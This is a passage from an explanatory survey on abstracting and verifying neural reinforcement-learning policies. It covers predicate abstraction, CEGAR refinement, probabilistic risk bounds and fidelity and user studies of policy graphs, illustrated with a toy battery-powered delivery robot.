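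Must arrows also help to identify real paths. The path "Go to low battery, then Charge" is real, because the Go arrow has a witness and every low-battery state charges. *Abstraction for Falsification* (Ball, Kupferman and Yorsh, 2005) adds backward must arrows, where every state in the target group has a predecessor in the source group. Its example is a program step that subtracts 3 from x, with the predicate x > 6. The arrow from x > 6 to itself is a backward must arrow, because every number above 6 is the result of subtracting 3 from a larger number. It is not an ordinary must arrow, because 7, 8 and 9 fall to 6 or below. If a path consists of backward must arrows followed by ordinary must arrows, some real run follows it, though the state in the first group where that run begins may not be a permitted start.

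Another of their ideas would suit readers well. They attach to each arrow a condition under which the move is certain. In the robot's two-group graph, the labels would be:

- Charge, if b = 1
- Go and keep travelling, if x ≤ 3 and b ≥ 2
- Go and arrive, if x = 4 and b ≥ 2

A reader who knows that runs start with b ≥ 2 could then see, without any extra groups, that the robot never charges first. A tool can work out such conditions from the statements of an ordinary program, but for a neural policy the condition has to describe where the network switches from one action to another. In 2023, Vinzent and colleagues left precise descriptions of that boundary for future work.

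### How likely an unsafe state is

If outcomes depend on chance, an unsafe group may be reachable but very unlikely to be reached, and an arrow alone doesn't show how likely that is. Suppose each Go has a 10% chance of using two units of charge. The robot can now be stranded if it goes when b = 2. Working backwards from x = 5, we find that a delivery starting with b = 2 has an 11.6% chance of leaving the robot stranded. For the other three starts, the chance is between 9.1% and 9.2%.

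The 2026 extension by Vinzent and colleagues focuses on the highest of these numbers. They define a policy's risk as the probability of reaching an unsafe state from the worst permitted start, and assume the worst outcome wherever the model allows several without giving their probabilities. The robot's risk is therefore 11.6%. Their program computes a lower and an upper bound on the risk, using a different method for each.

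The upper bound comes from the graph. In the travelling group, the most dangerous step is to go when b = 2, which has a 10% chance of stranding the robot and a 90% chance of keeping it in the group. In the graph, the robot could repeat this step until it is stranded, so the upper bound is 1. The real robot would charge after the first such step, so paths that repeat it are spurious, but they count towards the bound until the program removes them by adding predicates.

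The lower bound comes from real runs. A run from b = 2 is stranded after one step with probability 0.1, so the risk is at least 0.1. The program adds the probabilities of several runs only after checking that they are all possible from one common start state. A run from b = 3 is stranded on the second step with probability 0.09, but adding this to the 0.1 from b = 2 would give 0.19, which is more than the risk from any start.

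For the robot, this simple calculation gives an interval from 0.1 to 1. The program keeps narrowing such intervals until each is at most 0.05 wide or the program exceeds its limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. Vinzent and colleagues tested it on 32 combinations of task and policy, and it finished 16. The table shows a selection, with the number of neurons per hidden layer. "Filtered" means the policy had the applicability filter.

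| Task and policy | Interval | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 blocks, 32 neurons, ignores costs | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 seconds |
| 4 blocks, 64 neurons, ignores costs | 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,553 seconds |
| 4 blocks, 32 neurons, considers costs, filtered | 0.17 to 0.44 | unfinished |
| 8 blocks, 16 neurons, ignores costs | 0.95 to 1 | 454 seconds |
| Transport, all four policies | 0.1 to 1 | unfinished |

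In these versions of the tasks, a block may fall onto the table, and a truck carrying more than one package may drop one. From the worst start, the policy puts too many blocks on the table about a quarter of the time. The interval for this probability, 0.25 to 0.27, is precise enough to be useful.

The Transport interval, from 0.1 to 1, is much less informative. The program had found real unsafe runs with a total probability of 0.1 and had not yet ruled out any higher risk, so the midpoint, 0.55, is not an estimate of the risk. Ten of the 16 unfinished intervals were from 0.1 to 1, while five were less than 0.3 wide. Even an unfinished interval can be useful. One runs from 0.17 to 0.44, so the risk must be below 0.5, but it could be above or below 0.3.

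Ten of the 16 finished intervals lie between 0.95 and 1. The policies in these ten cases are almost certain to reach an unsafe state from their worst start, but they may be much safer from other starts. General-purpose probabilistic model checkers, the existing alternative, could handle only one of the 32 cases.

### Policies that choose actions at random

Some policies give each action a probability and then pick one at random according to those probabilities. They usually compute the probabilities with a function called softmax, which never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. A graph without numbers would then contain every move the environment allows, so a reader would learn nothing about the policy from it.

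*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Bacci and Parker, therefore puts an interval of probabilities on each arrow. Suppose the robot chose its action at random, and the probability of Go rose from 0.7 at b = 2 to 0.98 at b = 5. The good-battery group would then have the interval [0.7, 0.98] for Go. The robot would choose Go with probability at least 0.7 in every state in the group, so an interval that starts above zero is similar to a must arrow.

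To bound the risk, the program assumes the worst value in each interval at every step. For any state s in a group A, this gives

Pr(s reaches failure within k steps) ≤ Pr_max(A reaches failure within k steps)

where Pr_max is the largest probability that the intervals allow. Choosing the safest value in each interval does not give a true lower bound, because the calculation still follows the most dangerous part of each group, and the real policy might never enter it.

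The bound also depends heavily on the shape of the groups. In one test, a policy had to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. With rectangular groups, the upper bound on the probability of failure was 0.63. With eight-sided groups and otherwise the same settings, it was 0, so the ball never stops within 20 steps and the 0.63 came entirely from the coarse grouping. For a cruise controller over seven steps, the bounds ranged from 0.031 to 0.62, depending on the settings. All of them are valid, so the lowest is the most informative, but none applies beyond the seventh step.

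Their earlier paper, *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020), has the same limitation. It studied policies whose actions sometimes go wrong, for instance by being carried out twice with probability 0.2. They mapped the start states of a balancing pendulum, coloured by the upper bound on the probability of failure within seven steps. After 50 rounds of refinement, the map showed new safe areas, although the policy had not changed. A high value on such a map can therefore mean either a dangerous start state or a group of states that is still too coarse.

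An arrow whose probability interval starts at zero may stand for a rare event or for one that can't happen at all. In the method described in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026), over-approximation can add transitions that never occurred in the sampled data, and their intervals start at zero.

### Bounds and counted frequencies

A percentage on an arrow could be a frequency, which averages over the steps in recorded runs, or a bound, which covers every state in the group where the arrow starts. In the original model, the recorded runs gave a chance of 1/6 that a travelling robot arrives on its next step. The bounds for the same arrow would be [0, 1], because some travelling states never lead straight to arrival and others always do.

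Several numbers are correct for whole deliveries by the robot that sometimes uses two units of charge. Suppose again that nine in ten deliveries start with a full battery and the rest are split equally among the other starts.

| Number | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Share of deliveries stranded in the long run | 9.2% |
| Risk from the worst start | 11.6% |
| Lower bound from one real run | 10% |
| Upper bound from the coarse graph | 100% |

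The long-run share helps in deciding how many rescues to plan for. It would change if more deliveries started with b = 2, but the worst-case risk would not. The lower bound of 10% is higher than the long-run share because it applies only to the worst start.

More recordings make the estimated share more accurate, but only more computation improves the bounds. The difference matters most when the number is zero. If the robot made 20 deliveries, there would be about a 15% chance that none ended in stranding, which would make the recorded frequency zero despite the real risk. An upper bound of zero, as for the original robot, proves that stranding is impossible in the model.

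## Refining the summary where a reader has a question

The robot's two-group graph contains a false path on which the robot charges before it moves. We could reject it by looking at the table of runs, but nobody has such a table for a large policy. A tool then has to check whether any real run follows a given path and, if none does, find predicates that remove it. Verification researchers have automated both steps, although they aimed to prove policies safe.

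### The CEGAR loop

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, is a method that Edmund Clarke and colleagues published in 2000. It works as follows:

1. Build the abstract graph with the current predicates.
2. Look for a path from a start group to an unsafe group. If there is none, the system is safe.
3. Look for a real run that takes the same actions. If there is one, the system is unsafe.
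4. If there isn't, the path is spurious. Add predicates that help to rule it out, and go back to step 1.

Vinzent and colleagues extended this loop to neural policies in 2023. Their program begins with no predicates, so the robot's 36 states would all be in one group, including both the permitted starts and the stranded states. The path from start to unsafe then has no steps, and it is real only if some start state is stranded. None is, because every start has b ≥ 2. The program therefore adds the two conditions that define "stranded", x ≤ 4 and b ≤ 0, as predicates. They divide the states the same way as the predicates we chose by hand earlier, x ≤ 4 and b ≥ 1, so the next graph is the one with "travelling" and "arrived". That graph has no path to a stranded state, so the proof is finished after one refinement.

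### When the environment blocks the path

If a path has steps, the program first checks it without the network. It uses a solver to test whether any start state allows the first action, then the first two, and so on to the end of the path. These tests take little compute because the constraints don't include any neurons.

The path on which the robot goes five times and is still travelling fails at this stage, because the fifth move ends at x = 5. The program repairs the graph using weakest preconditions. The weakest precondition of a statement for an action is exactly what must be true before the action for the statement to be true afterwards. We find it by substitution. Go replaces x with x + 1, so x ≤ 4 is true after a Go exactly when x + 1 ≤ 4, that is, x ≤ 3, was true before it. Going back through all five moves gives x ≤ 3, x ≤ 2, x ≤ 1, x ≤ 0 and finally x ≤ −1, which is impossible.

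The program adds the whole series of thresholds because the graph carries only the truth values of its predicates from one step to the next. If we added only x ≤ 3, a path could stay in the group x ≤ 3 for any number of moves. With all the thresholds, each Go leads to the next position, and five Go actions always lead to the destination.

### When the network picks another action

The path on which the robot charges first fails for a different reason. The environment allows Charge in the start state (0,2), so the program has a candidate run. It then evaluates the network on each state of that run, and the network outputs Go in (0,2). We assume the solver's witness for the Charge arrow is (0,1).

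The perfect predicate would be "the network picks Charge". Vinzent and Hoffmann don't use such predicates in *Neural Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, a 2022 workshop paper, because each one would add another copy of the network to the solver's constraints, and problems with several copies soon become infeasible. This predicate also wouldn't help a reader much, because it would mark the states in which the robot charges without describing what they have in common.

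Instead, the program approximates the boundary between the two actions with thresholds on single variables. Vinzent and colleagues tried two ways of choosing them.

Concretization exclusion separates the state where the run failed from all other states. It adds thresholds on either side of each of the state's values. For (0,2), these are x ≥ 1, b ≤ 1 and b ≥ 3. (There would also be x ≤ −1, but no state satisfies it.)

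Witness splitting compares the failed state with the witness. For each variable on which they differ, it adds one threshold next to the witness's value. The states (0,2) and (0,1) differ only in the battery, so the only new predicate is b ≥ 2.

Both repairs remove the path, but concretization exclusion leaves a graph of eight groups and witness splitting one of four:

| Action | From | To |
| --- | --- | --- |
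| Go | travelling, b ≥ 2 | travelling, b ≥ 2 |
| Go | travelling, b ≥ 2 | travelling, b = 1 |
| Go | travelling, b ≥ 2 | arrived, b ≥ 2 |
| Go | travelling, b ≥ 2 | arrived, b = 1 |
| Charge | travelling, b = 1 | travelling, b ≥ 2 |

All four start states belong to "travelling, b ≥ 2", which has no Charge arrow, so the robot can't charge first. The reader also learns that this is because the robot charges only when b = 1.

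The result depends partly on which states the solver returns. If its candidate run had started from (0,4), concretization exclusion would have added b ≤ 3 and b ≥ 5. The start state (0,2) would then still share a group with (0,1), and the false path would remain for another round. Witness splitting would again have added b ≥ 2, because it always cuts next to the witness.

### Why the loop ends

In step 3, the program tries only one candidate run. To find out whether any start state gives a real run, the solver would need a copy of the network for every step of the path, which is why bounded model checking is so slow. The program may therefore treat a path as spurious when a real run follows it from another start state.

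This takes extra rounds but doesn't lead to a wrong verdict. Vinzent and colleagues prove that every refinement separates at least two states that were in the same group, so the process must end because there are finitely many states. The robot has 36 states, so it needs at most 35 refinements. In the worst case, every state ends up in its own group, and that graph has no spurious paths.

Such a graph is no longer a summary, so the number of predicates the loop needs in practice matters. The table shows some of the runs with witness splitting. "Network rounds" are refinements the program made because the network picked another action.

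| Policy | Verdict | Predicates | Rounds | Network rounds | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 blocks, 16 neurons per layer | safe | 19 | 10 | 3 | 8.6 |
| 6 blocks, 64 neurons per layer | safe | 34 | 19 | 7 | 5,934 |
| 8 blocks, 16 neurons per layer | safe | 64 | 32 | 7 | 29,156 |
| 8-puzzle, 64 neurons per layer | safe | 128 | 66 | 12 | 42,286 |
| Transport, 32 neurons per layer | unsafe | 39 | 22 | 20 | 64 |

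The Blocksworld and 8-puzzle policies in the table ignore move costs. The 8-puzzle proof took nearly the full 12-hour time limit, and Vinzent and colleagues put the program's practical limit at about 80 predicates, with some exceptions. Even so, nothing else they tried could prove any of the policies safe. They also translated the networks into the input language of nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, and ran several of its algorithms. Some found unsafe runs, occasionally faster than the new program. Concretization exclusion was faster than witness splitting on 11 policies, mostly easy ones, but reached a verdict on three fewer policies overall.

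Nineteen predicates are already a lot for a reader, and 128 are far too many. In most of these runs, the environment caused more of the rounds than the network did. Many of the predicates therefore describe how the actions work, which the reader may already know. Transport is the exception, and Vinzent and colleagues suspect that the program spent those rounds searching for the right start state.

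### Choosing predicates by what matters to the decision

Witness splitting can add predicates that are irrelevant to the policy. Suppose the solver's witness for the Charge arrow had been (3,1) instead of (0,1). That state differs from (0,2) in both variables, so the program would add x ≤ 2 as well as b ≥ 2, even though the robot's position doesn't affect what it does.

Later in 2023, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, tried to leave out such variables. They borrowed a method called VERIX from research on explaining image classifiers. It starts from the witness and lets a set of variables move towards their values in the failed state while keeping the rest fixed. If v_w is a variable's value in the witness and v_f its value in the failed state, the variable may take any value v between them with

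|v − v_w| ≤ ε |v_f − v_w|

where ε is between 0 and 1. If the network picks the same action for all the permitted combinations, the variables in the set are irrelevant. The program tries to add one variable at a time to the set, beginning with those that seem to affect the network's outputs least, and a solver checks each attempt. The variables that it can't add are the relevant ones. A binary search then finds the smallest ε, to within 0.05, for which at least one variable is relevant.

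For the robot, x can move from 3 to 0 while b stays at 1, and the network still picks Charge. Position is irrelevant, so only b ≥ 2 remains.

The experiments covered 18 Blocksworld and 8-puzzle policies and seven versions of the program, each run ten times with different random seeds. At least one version reached a verdict on 16 of the policies. A version that used the relevance test was fastest on average for seven policies, and one that used all the variables was fastest for five. Using only the variable that most affected the outputs was fastest for three, and choosing variables and thresholds at random was fastest for one. On nine policies, all seven versions had times of the same order of magnitude. The authors call the results "highly inconclusive" and suspect that their test problems are too small to show the benefit.

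The relevance test made each repair more selective. For one policy with six blocks, the average number of predicates added because of the network fell from 30 to 17. But the loop needed 31 rounds instead of 20 and added more predicates for other reasons, so the total fell only from 48 to 45.

They also tried other positions for the threshold. Placing it halfway between the two states was usually worse than placing it next to the witness. For the robot, for example, the midpoint of b = 1 and b = 4 is 2.5, so the program would separate b ≤ 2 from b ≥ 3 and miss the point where the action changes.

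These experiments could test only speed. A reader might still prefer the relevance test, because a graph that splits only on b ≥ 2 is easier to understand than one that also splits on x ≤ 2 for no reason.

### "Can it charge twice?"

CEGAR checks whether a run can reach a certain kind of state, but charging twice is a property of the whole run. We could add a variable that counts charges, but in a tool for readers it is more natural to let the reader pick a path in the graph and have the program test it.

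The four-group graph has a path Go, Charge, Go, Charge. Suppose the program tests it from (0,2) with witness splitting, and each witness has the same position as the robot. The run begins correctly with (0,2), (1,1), (1,5) and (2,4), but in (2,4) the network picks Go instead of Charge. The new predicate would be b ≥ 2, which the graph already has. The weakest precondition of b ≥ 2 for the preceding Go is b ≥ 3, which is new. The reader then finds a slightly longer path with two charges, and the program tests it the same way.

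| Moves between the two charges | Where the run fails | New predicates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2,4), network picks Go | b ≥ 3 |
| 2 | (3,3), network picks Go | b ≥ 4 |
| 3 | (4,2), network picks Go | b ≥ 5 |
| 4 | (5,1), Charge not applicable | x ≥ 1, x ≥ 2, x ≥ 3, x ≥ 4 |

By the fourth test, the graph distinguishes every battery level and still has a path with two charges. The robot doesn't charge a second time because it reaches the end of the corridor first, so no set of thresholds on b can settle the question. The position thresholds in the last row do settle it, but every state then has its own group, so the summary has 28 groups and contains the same information as the table of runs.

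The relation x + b ≥ 6, which holds only after the last charge, does much better. Neither repair can produce it, because both use thresholds on single variables. In 2022 Vinzent and Hoffmann left other linear constraints for future work. The relation can be found from weakest preconditions, but a person or a more sophisticated program has to recognise the pattern. To arrive without charging again, the robot needs b ≥ 2 at x = 4. Going back one move at a time gives b ≥ 3 at x = 3, b ≥ 4 at x = 2 and b ≥ 5 at x = 1. In each case the lowest sufficient battery level lies on the line x + b = 6.

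Adding x + b ≥ 6 to the four-group graph gives five groups. It still has the false Charge arrow that we removed earlier with x ≥ 1. A program could find this predicate by comparing (0,1), the arrow's only witness, with a state that a run does reach, such as (1,1). The final graph has six groups and eight arrows:

| Group | States | Arrows out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | x = 0, b ≥ 2 | Go to Before charge or Low |
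| Before charge | x ≥ 1, b ≥ 2, x + b ≤ 5 | Go to Before charge or Low |
| Low | x from 1 to 4, b = 1 | Charge to After charge |
| After charge | x ≤ 4, x + b ≥ 6 | Go to After charge or either arrived group |
| Arrived, b ≥ 2 | x = 5, b ≥ 2 | none |
| Arrived, b = 1 | x = 5, b = 1 | none |

Every path from Start to an arrived group goes through Low exactly once, so every run that arrives charges exactly once.

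Two loops remain, at "Before charge" and "After charge", so a reader could still conclude that the robot may drive forever. Adding the other position thresholds removes the loops but increases the graph to 14 groups, half the number of reachable states. A tool could instead keep the small graph and print next to it that every run arrives within ten steps, the limit we worked out earlier from the environment model.

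### What changes when a reader drives the refinement

A proof of safety has to eliminate every path to an unsafe state. A reader's question may concern only one path, so the program can stop as soon as it has an answer. If no such path is left in the graph, the answer is no. If the program finds a real run, the answer is yes, and the program can show the run. Until one of these happens, the program should report the answer as unknown, because one failed candidate run doesn't rule out the others.

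In the programs described so far, a new predicate applies to the whole graph. For example, b ≥ 2 was meant to separate two kinds of travelling state, but it also split the arrived states, which nobody had asked about. Lazy abstraction, which Thomas Henzinger and colleagues introduced for ordinary programs in 2002, refines only the parts of the graph that need more detail. For the robot, we could use b ≥ 2 only in travelling, x + b ≥ 6 only where the battery is good, and x ≥ 1 only where it is low. The state (0,1) then forms its own group, which no run in the graph can reach. The remaining four groups and five arrows are enough to answer both questions about charging.

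We can get the same graph by merging groups again once the reader has an answer. Merging Start with "Before charge", and the two arrived groups with each other, again leaves four groups and five arrows. But some merges bring back false paths. If we merged "Before charge" with "After charge" because both have a good battery, the graph would again have a path with two charges. The tool can check for this beforehand by searching the graph a merge would produce for paths that contradict an earlier answer, which doesn't require the solver.

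Missing arrows stay missing after a split, so the solver needn't test them again. Vinzent and colleagues also reuse witnesses. For example, (0,2) was a witness for the Go arrow from travelling to travelling, and it leads to (1,1). After the split at b ≥ 2, the same witness proves that there is a Go arrow from "travelling, b ≥ 2" to "travelling, b = 1", so no new test is needed.

In the 2023 experiments, reuse made the program faster on 17 policies, though often only slightly. In one case the time fell from 5,041 seconds to 604. Guiding the search for unsafe paths had a much larger effect. The program first explored the groups that looked most similar to an unsafe state, and it stopped at the first unsafe path. Without this guidance, it reached a verdict on seven fewer policies. A tool for readers would benefit less from the guidance, because it can't show the whole graph until it has finished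 building it. But Vinzent and colleagues report that reuse helps much more when the search is unguided, so reuse may help a reader more than it helped them.

### Adding detail until the user's alternative fails

The closest existing system to this kind of refinement explains plans rather than neural networks. *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) describes a system in which a user who is puzzled by a robot's plan suggests an alternative, or foil. The system assumes that the user knows a simplified version of the task, in which some facts are missing, and adds facts to this version until the foil no longer works.

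In the paper's example, a Mars rover needs its battery above 75% to take a rock sample, so it plans to visit its lander first to recharge. A user who knows nothing about the battery asks why it doesn't drive straight to the rock. The system needs to add only the 75% requirement and can leave out everything else about batteries, storage and solar panels. An engineer might instead ask why the rover doesn't recharge from its solar panels on the way, and the system would answer that the panels are not active.

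An earlier version, *Hierarchical Expertise Level Modeling for User Specific Contrastive Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018), makes the connection to CEGAR explicit. Foils correspond to counterexamples, and the added facts correspond to new predicates. In CEGAR the predicates used so far are known, but here the facts the user is missing are not, so the system looks for the simplest versions of the task in which all the user's foils would work. Facts that refute the foils in those versions also refute them in any more detailed version the user might have in mind.

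Finding the smallest set of facts is NP-complete, so the search time can grow very quickly with the number of facts. A faster method repeatedly picks the fact that refutes the most remaining foils per change it requires to the user's version of the task. In a rover benchmark with 12 possible facts and four foils, the exact search took 204 seconds on average and the faster method took 49, while the average number of changes rose by only about 5%. On average, two facts were enough to refute all four foils.

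Sreedharan and colleagues also tested whether less detail helps people. They asked 28 students to play a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before they could push a box, without telling them the rules. After an invalid move, half of the students saw the full state and all the rules. The other half saw a simplified version built around one unmet condition, with more conditions added if they kept failing. The students with the simplified version finished in 163.5 seconds on average, compared with 200.9 seconds for the others, and rated the task about half as mentally demanding. The experiment supports starting with a coarse view, but the groups were small, and the students received more detail because they failed, not because they asked for it.

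In *RADAR-X* (2020), users can also describe part of a foil instead of writing a complete plan. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes explanation as an exchange in which the user can raise another foil after each answer, much as a reader of a summary might split one group and then another.

For the delivery robot, a user who knows only about position might ask why it doesn't go five times from (0,2). Telling the user about the battery refutes this foil, because the robot would be at (2,0) after two moves and Go wouldn't be applicable. But no extra detail about the environment can refute the suggestion to go from (4,1), which would work and save a step. The robot charges there only because its policy selects that action. The 2021 system can also explain why a foil is less efficient than the robot's plan, but this one is more efficient. To answer such questions, a tool needs the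 kind of refinement that Vinzent and colleagues developed for paths blocked by the network. This refinement would separate the low-battery states from the others and show that the robot always charges when b = 1, whether or not it needs to.

### Refining the network instead of the states

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) also uses abstraction and refinement to explain neural networks, but it simplifies the network rather than the inputs. It explains a single prediction, such as why a network classifies an image as a particular traffic sign. The explanation is a set of pixels sufficient for the prediction, meaning that as long as these pixels keep their values, the others can change within a fixed limit without changing the classification.

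The program looks for a set from which it can't remove any more pixels. Checking each pixel in turn with a solver is slow for a large network, so the program merges neurons that behave similarly. It keeps track of the error this may cause, so the smaller network outputs a range of values for each class instead of a single number. If a set of pixels is sufficient for the smaller network, it is also sufficient for the original. If it isn't sufficient for the smaller network, the program runs the original network on the counterexample. If the classification changes, the pixel the program tried to remove has to stay in the explanation. Otherwise, the smaller network was too coarse, and the program splits some of its merged neurons and tries again.

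Refining a behaviour summary makes it larger, whereas refining a pixel explanation makes it smaller, because a more exact network allows the program to rule out more pixels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the explanation after 100 seconds contained 204 pixels on average, compared with 409 when the program used only the original network. On traffic signs, the average time for a complete explanation fell from 23,504 seconds to 10,235. Users can stop either kind of refinement early, because an unfinished set of pixels is still sufficient, though larger than necessary, and a coarse summary still includes every real run.

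For the robot in state (1,1), this method would report that b = 1 is enough to make it charge. No refinement of the network would let the method report whether the robot will charge again.

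## Testing the summary against the policy and with readers

Researchers can test a summary's fidelity, meaning whether it describes the policy correctly, by comparing its predictions with what the policy does. This test doesn't require readers. To find out whether people understand the summary, researchers have to show it to them and ask questions. A summary can pass either test and fail the other. For example, a list of every state and the action the policy takes in it would be perfectly accurate but almost useless to a reader.

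### Predicting the next action

McCalmone and colleagues define fidelity as the share of the policy's actions that match the action the graph gives for the current group. They let each trained agent act for about 2,000 steps and averaged the results over ten graphs per method. In four of their five tasks, the CAPS graphs did about as well as or better than graphs from two earlier methods. The exception was a small grid, where Topin and Veloso's method could almost memorise the right action for each state. The scores appear only in a bar chart, so the differences are hard to quantify.

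In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso set a harder test, predicting the agent's actions several steps ahead. They generated 100 random versions of their item-making task, each with 32,768 states, and followed 1,000 runs in each. Accuracy fell for steps further ahead only when outcomes involved chance. The paper's accuracies of 93% and 98.7% concern which features matter in a state, not which action the agent takes.

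A summary can have high average fidelity and still be useless. The robot's graph with the groups "travelling" and "arrived" predicts Go for every travelling state, because Go is the more frequent action there. This prediction is correct for 20 of the 24 decisions in the robot's four runs, a fidelity of 83%. But it misses all four charges, the only decisions that a reader might have trouble guessing. The rule "go if b ≥ 2, otherwise charge" is correct for all 24 decisions.

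It helps to calculate the accuracy for each action separately and then average. "Always go" gets 100% of the Go decisions and 0% of the charges, so it averages 50%, the same as tossing a coin. This average still treats all missed charges alike, although their consequences differ. If the robot didn't charge in (1,1), it would be stranded one step later, but if it didn't charge in (4,1), it would arrive a step sooner.

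We can also test whether a graph predicts the next group, but graphs with large groups have an advantage on this test. If all the states were in one group, every prediction would be right. In the robot's graph with "travelling" and "arrived", predicting the most frequent next group is right in 20 of 24 steps. After we split the travelling group at b ≥ 2, the same method is right in only 16 steps, even though the graph now predicts every action correctly.

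Domènech i Vila and colleagues found a similar effect in the cooking game Overcooked-AI. They calculated how probable the original agents' runs were under graphs with different sets of predicates. In all five kitchens, the graph with the fewest predicates scored best, which they attribute to its simpler description of the world. Such a score is therefore a poor guide to which predicates a reader needs.

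A policy predicate abstraction needs a different test, because it contains every move the policy can make. Every recorded move should therefore be in the graph, and if one is missing, either the environment model is wrong or the program has a bug. It is more useful to measure how much the graph rules out, and a simple way is to count the share of decisions for which it leaves only one possible action. For the robot, that share is 0 of 24 with a single travelling group and 24 of 24 after the split at b ≥ 2.

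### Substitute agents

A summary can also control the agent in place of the policy. In the Cartpole test described earlier, Climent and colleagues built such substitutes for 105 networks. After they added the two missing predicates, the substitutes kept the pole up for the full 200 steps in 78.16% of runs, compared with 78.65% for the networks.

Although these totals are almost identical, the individual runs differ. When a substitute and its network faced the same scenarios, the correlation between their movements was only 0.26 for the cart and 0.55 for the pole. For networks trained for 10,000 to 40,000 steps, the substitutes did better than the originals, with success rates above 80%. Climent and colleagues conclude that the graph gives a rough account of the general strategy but may not explain individual runs precisely.

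Another test used an agent that decided at random, at each step, whether to follow the network or the graph. It succeeded in 72.95% of runs. With random actions in place of the graph's, the success rate fell to 5.54%. So the graph's actions are usually compatible with the network's, even when they differ.

Domènech i Vila and colleagues compared greedy substitutes, which always take the most frequent action in a group, with stochastic ones, which pick each action as often as the original agent did in that group. In two of the five kitchens, the greedy substitutes consistently scored higher than the original agents. In another, the greedy substitutes couldn't function properly, while the stochastic ones scored almost as well as the originals. The researchers recommend stochastic graphs for explanations because they reproduce the original's behaviour more reliably.

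Greedy substitutes can also get stuck in unfamiliar situations. One spent 30.6% of its steps in groups absent from the recordings but entered only 37 such groups, so it probably kept returning to the same few.

We can build both kinds of substitute from the robot's graph with one travelling group. The greedy substitute always goes. The stochastic one charges with probability 1/6 wherever charging is possible, because 4 of the 24 recorded actions are charges. The table compares both with the rule based on b ≥ 2, weighting the four start states equally.

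| Substitute | Decisions that match the policy | Runs that arrive without being stranded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always go | 83% | 25% |
| Charge one time in six | 76% | 56% |
| Charge if b ≤ 1 | 100% | 100% |

The stochastic substitute matches fewer decisions than "always go" but completes more than twice as many runs. The results also depend on the start states. If nine deliveries in ten begin with a full battery, "always go" completes at least 90% of them, and from a full battery it arrives one step sooner than the real policy. An owner who looked only at completed deliveries and speed might think "always go" an excellent substitute, although it never charges the battery.

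### Larger groups and higher fidelity

*ATA* (2025) reports that abstract policy graphs with larger clusters had higher fidelity. This is surprising because a coarser description is usually less accurate. Merging all the robot's travelling states, for example, reduces fidelity from 100% to 83%.

The finding makes more sense if each cluster contains only states with the same action. The robot's 20 Go decisions could then form one large cluster or many small ones. With small clusters, a program has to place many more boundaries using the same recordings, and a new state is more likely to fall on the wrong side of one. Another possible explanation is that simple policies produce both large clusters and high fidelity. In that case, merging the clusters of a complicated policy wouldn't make its graph more accurate.

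*ATA* (Abstract-Train-Abstract) changes the policy as well as the graph. It trains the policy on groups of states instead of individual states, then combines these groups into larger clusters with one action each. The resulting graphs had up to 26.63% higher fidelity than those of the best earlier method, and the policies still earned competitive rewards.

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to train a policy on groups of states. The program divides the range of each variable into intervals, which splits the states into boxes. The network receives the lower and upper limits of the current box instead of the exact values, so it must choose the same action everywhere in the box. After training, the program checks properties such as "the car always reaches the hilltop". If a check fails, it splits the boxes where the problem occurred and trains the network again. This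 is a CEGAR loop in which refinement changes the policy as well as its description.

Jin and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network and property on six control tasks. Their program verified all 16 for the networks trained on boxes. For conventionally trained networks, the verification tool Verisig 2.0 verified only eight, and simulations revealed violations in three of the others. The two kinds of network earned similar rewards. One Mountain Car network earned −110 when trained on boxes and −111 when trained conventionally. On the B2 task, conventional training did slightly better, with −24 against −27.

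The size of the boxes can affect performance. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021) compares three sizes on several control tasks. On Pendulum, where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, even the largest boxes were good enough. On Mountain Car and Cartpole, smaller boxes gave better results.

Suppose we trained the robot with only two boxes, b ≤ 2 and b ≥ 3. To avoid being stranded, it would have to charge throughout the lower box, including at b = 2. The rule "charge if b ≤ 2" would then summarise its choices perfectly, but its runs would take 6.5 steps on average instead of 6. The robot would also be following a different policy, so we can't use this approach to explain one already in use.

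Neither high fidelity nor a policy with one action per box guarantees that people will understand the graph. Jin and colleagues measured safety, reward and robustness, but not how well people could read the result.

### Studies with readers

McCalmone and colleagues tested CAPS on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each worker saw one of three still images from Mountain Car. Most also saw a graph of the policy, made with CAPS, Topin and Veloso's method, or a 2016 method by Tom Zahavy and colleagues. The workers first had to find the group in the graph that matched the image. The researchers then told them the right group and asked which action the car would probably take next.

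| Graph | Answers | Right group | Right action | Both right | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – | 37 s |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% | 130 s |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% | 115 s |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% | 114 s |

According to the paper's abstract, 80% of users succeeded with CAPS, compared with 10% for the next best method. Those figures include only the 20 slowest answers for each method. Over all answers, the rates are 70% and 16%, which is still a large difference.

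Workers without a graph scored far below the roughly 33% expected from guessing randomly among the three actions. The researchers chose Mountain Car because its solution is counterintuitive. People tend to expect the car to accelerate straight towards the flag, but it has to rock back and forth first. The graphs therefore had to correct this expectation, which the CAPS graph usually did.

Only the CAPS graph had word labels for its groups, so we can't tell how much of its advantage came from the grouping and how much from the labels. The question about the next action was also fairly easy, because the workers already knew the right group and only had to look at the arrows leaving it. They did not have to predict anything further ahead, such as whether the car would roll back again before reaching the flag, though answering such questions is the main reason for summarising behaviour as a graph.

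Liu and colleagues ran a second study with about 50 students, using the later version of CAPS, whose graphs also show the number of steps to the goal and the probability of failure. Students answered three questions about the graph and could then ask up to three "what if" questions, such as what would happen if the agent took a different action. They rated their confidence in their understanding from 0 to 3 at the beginning and end.

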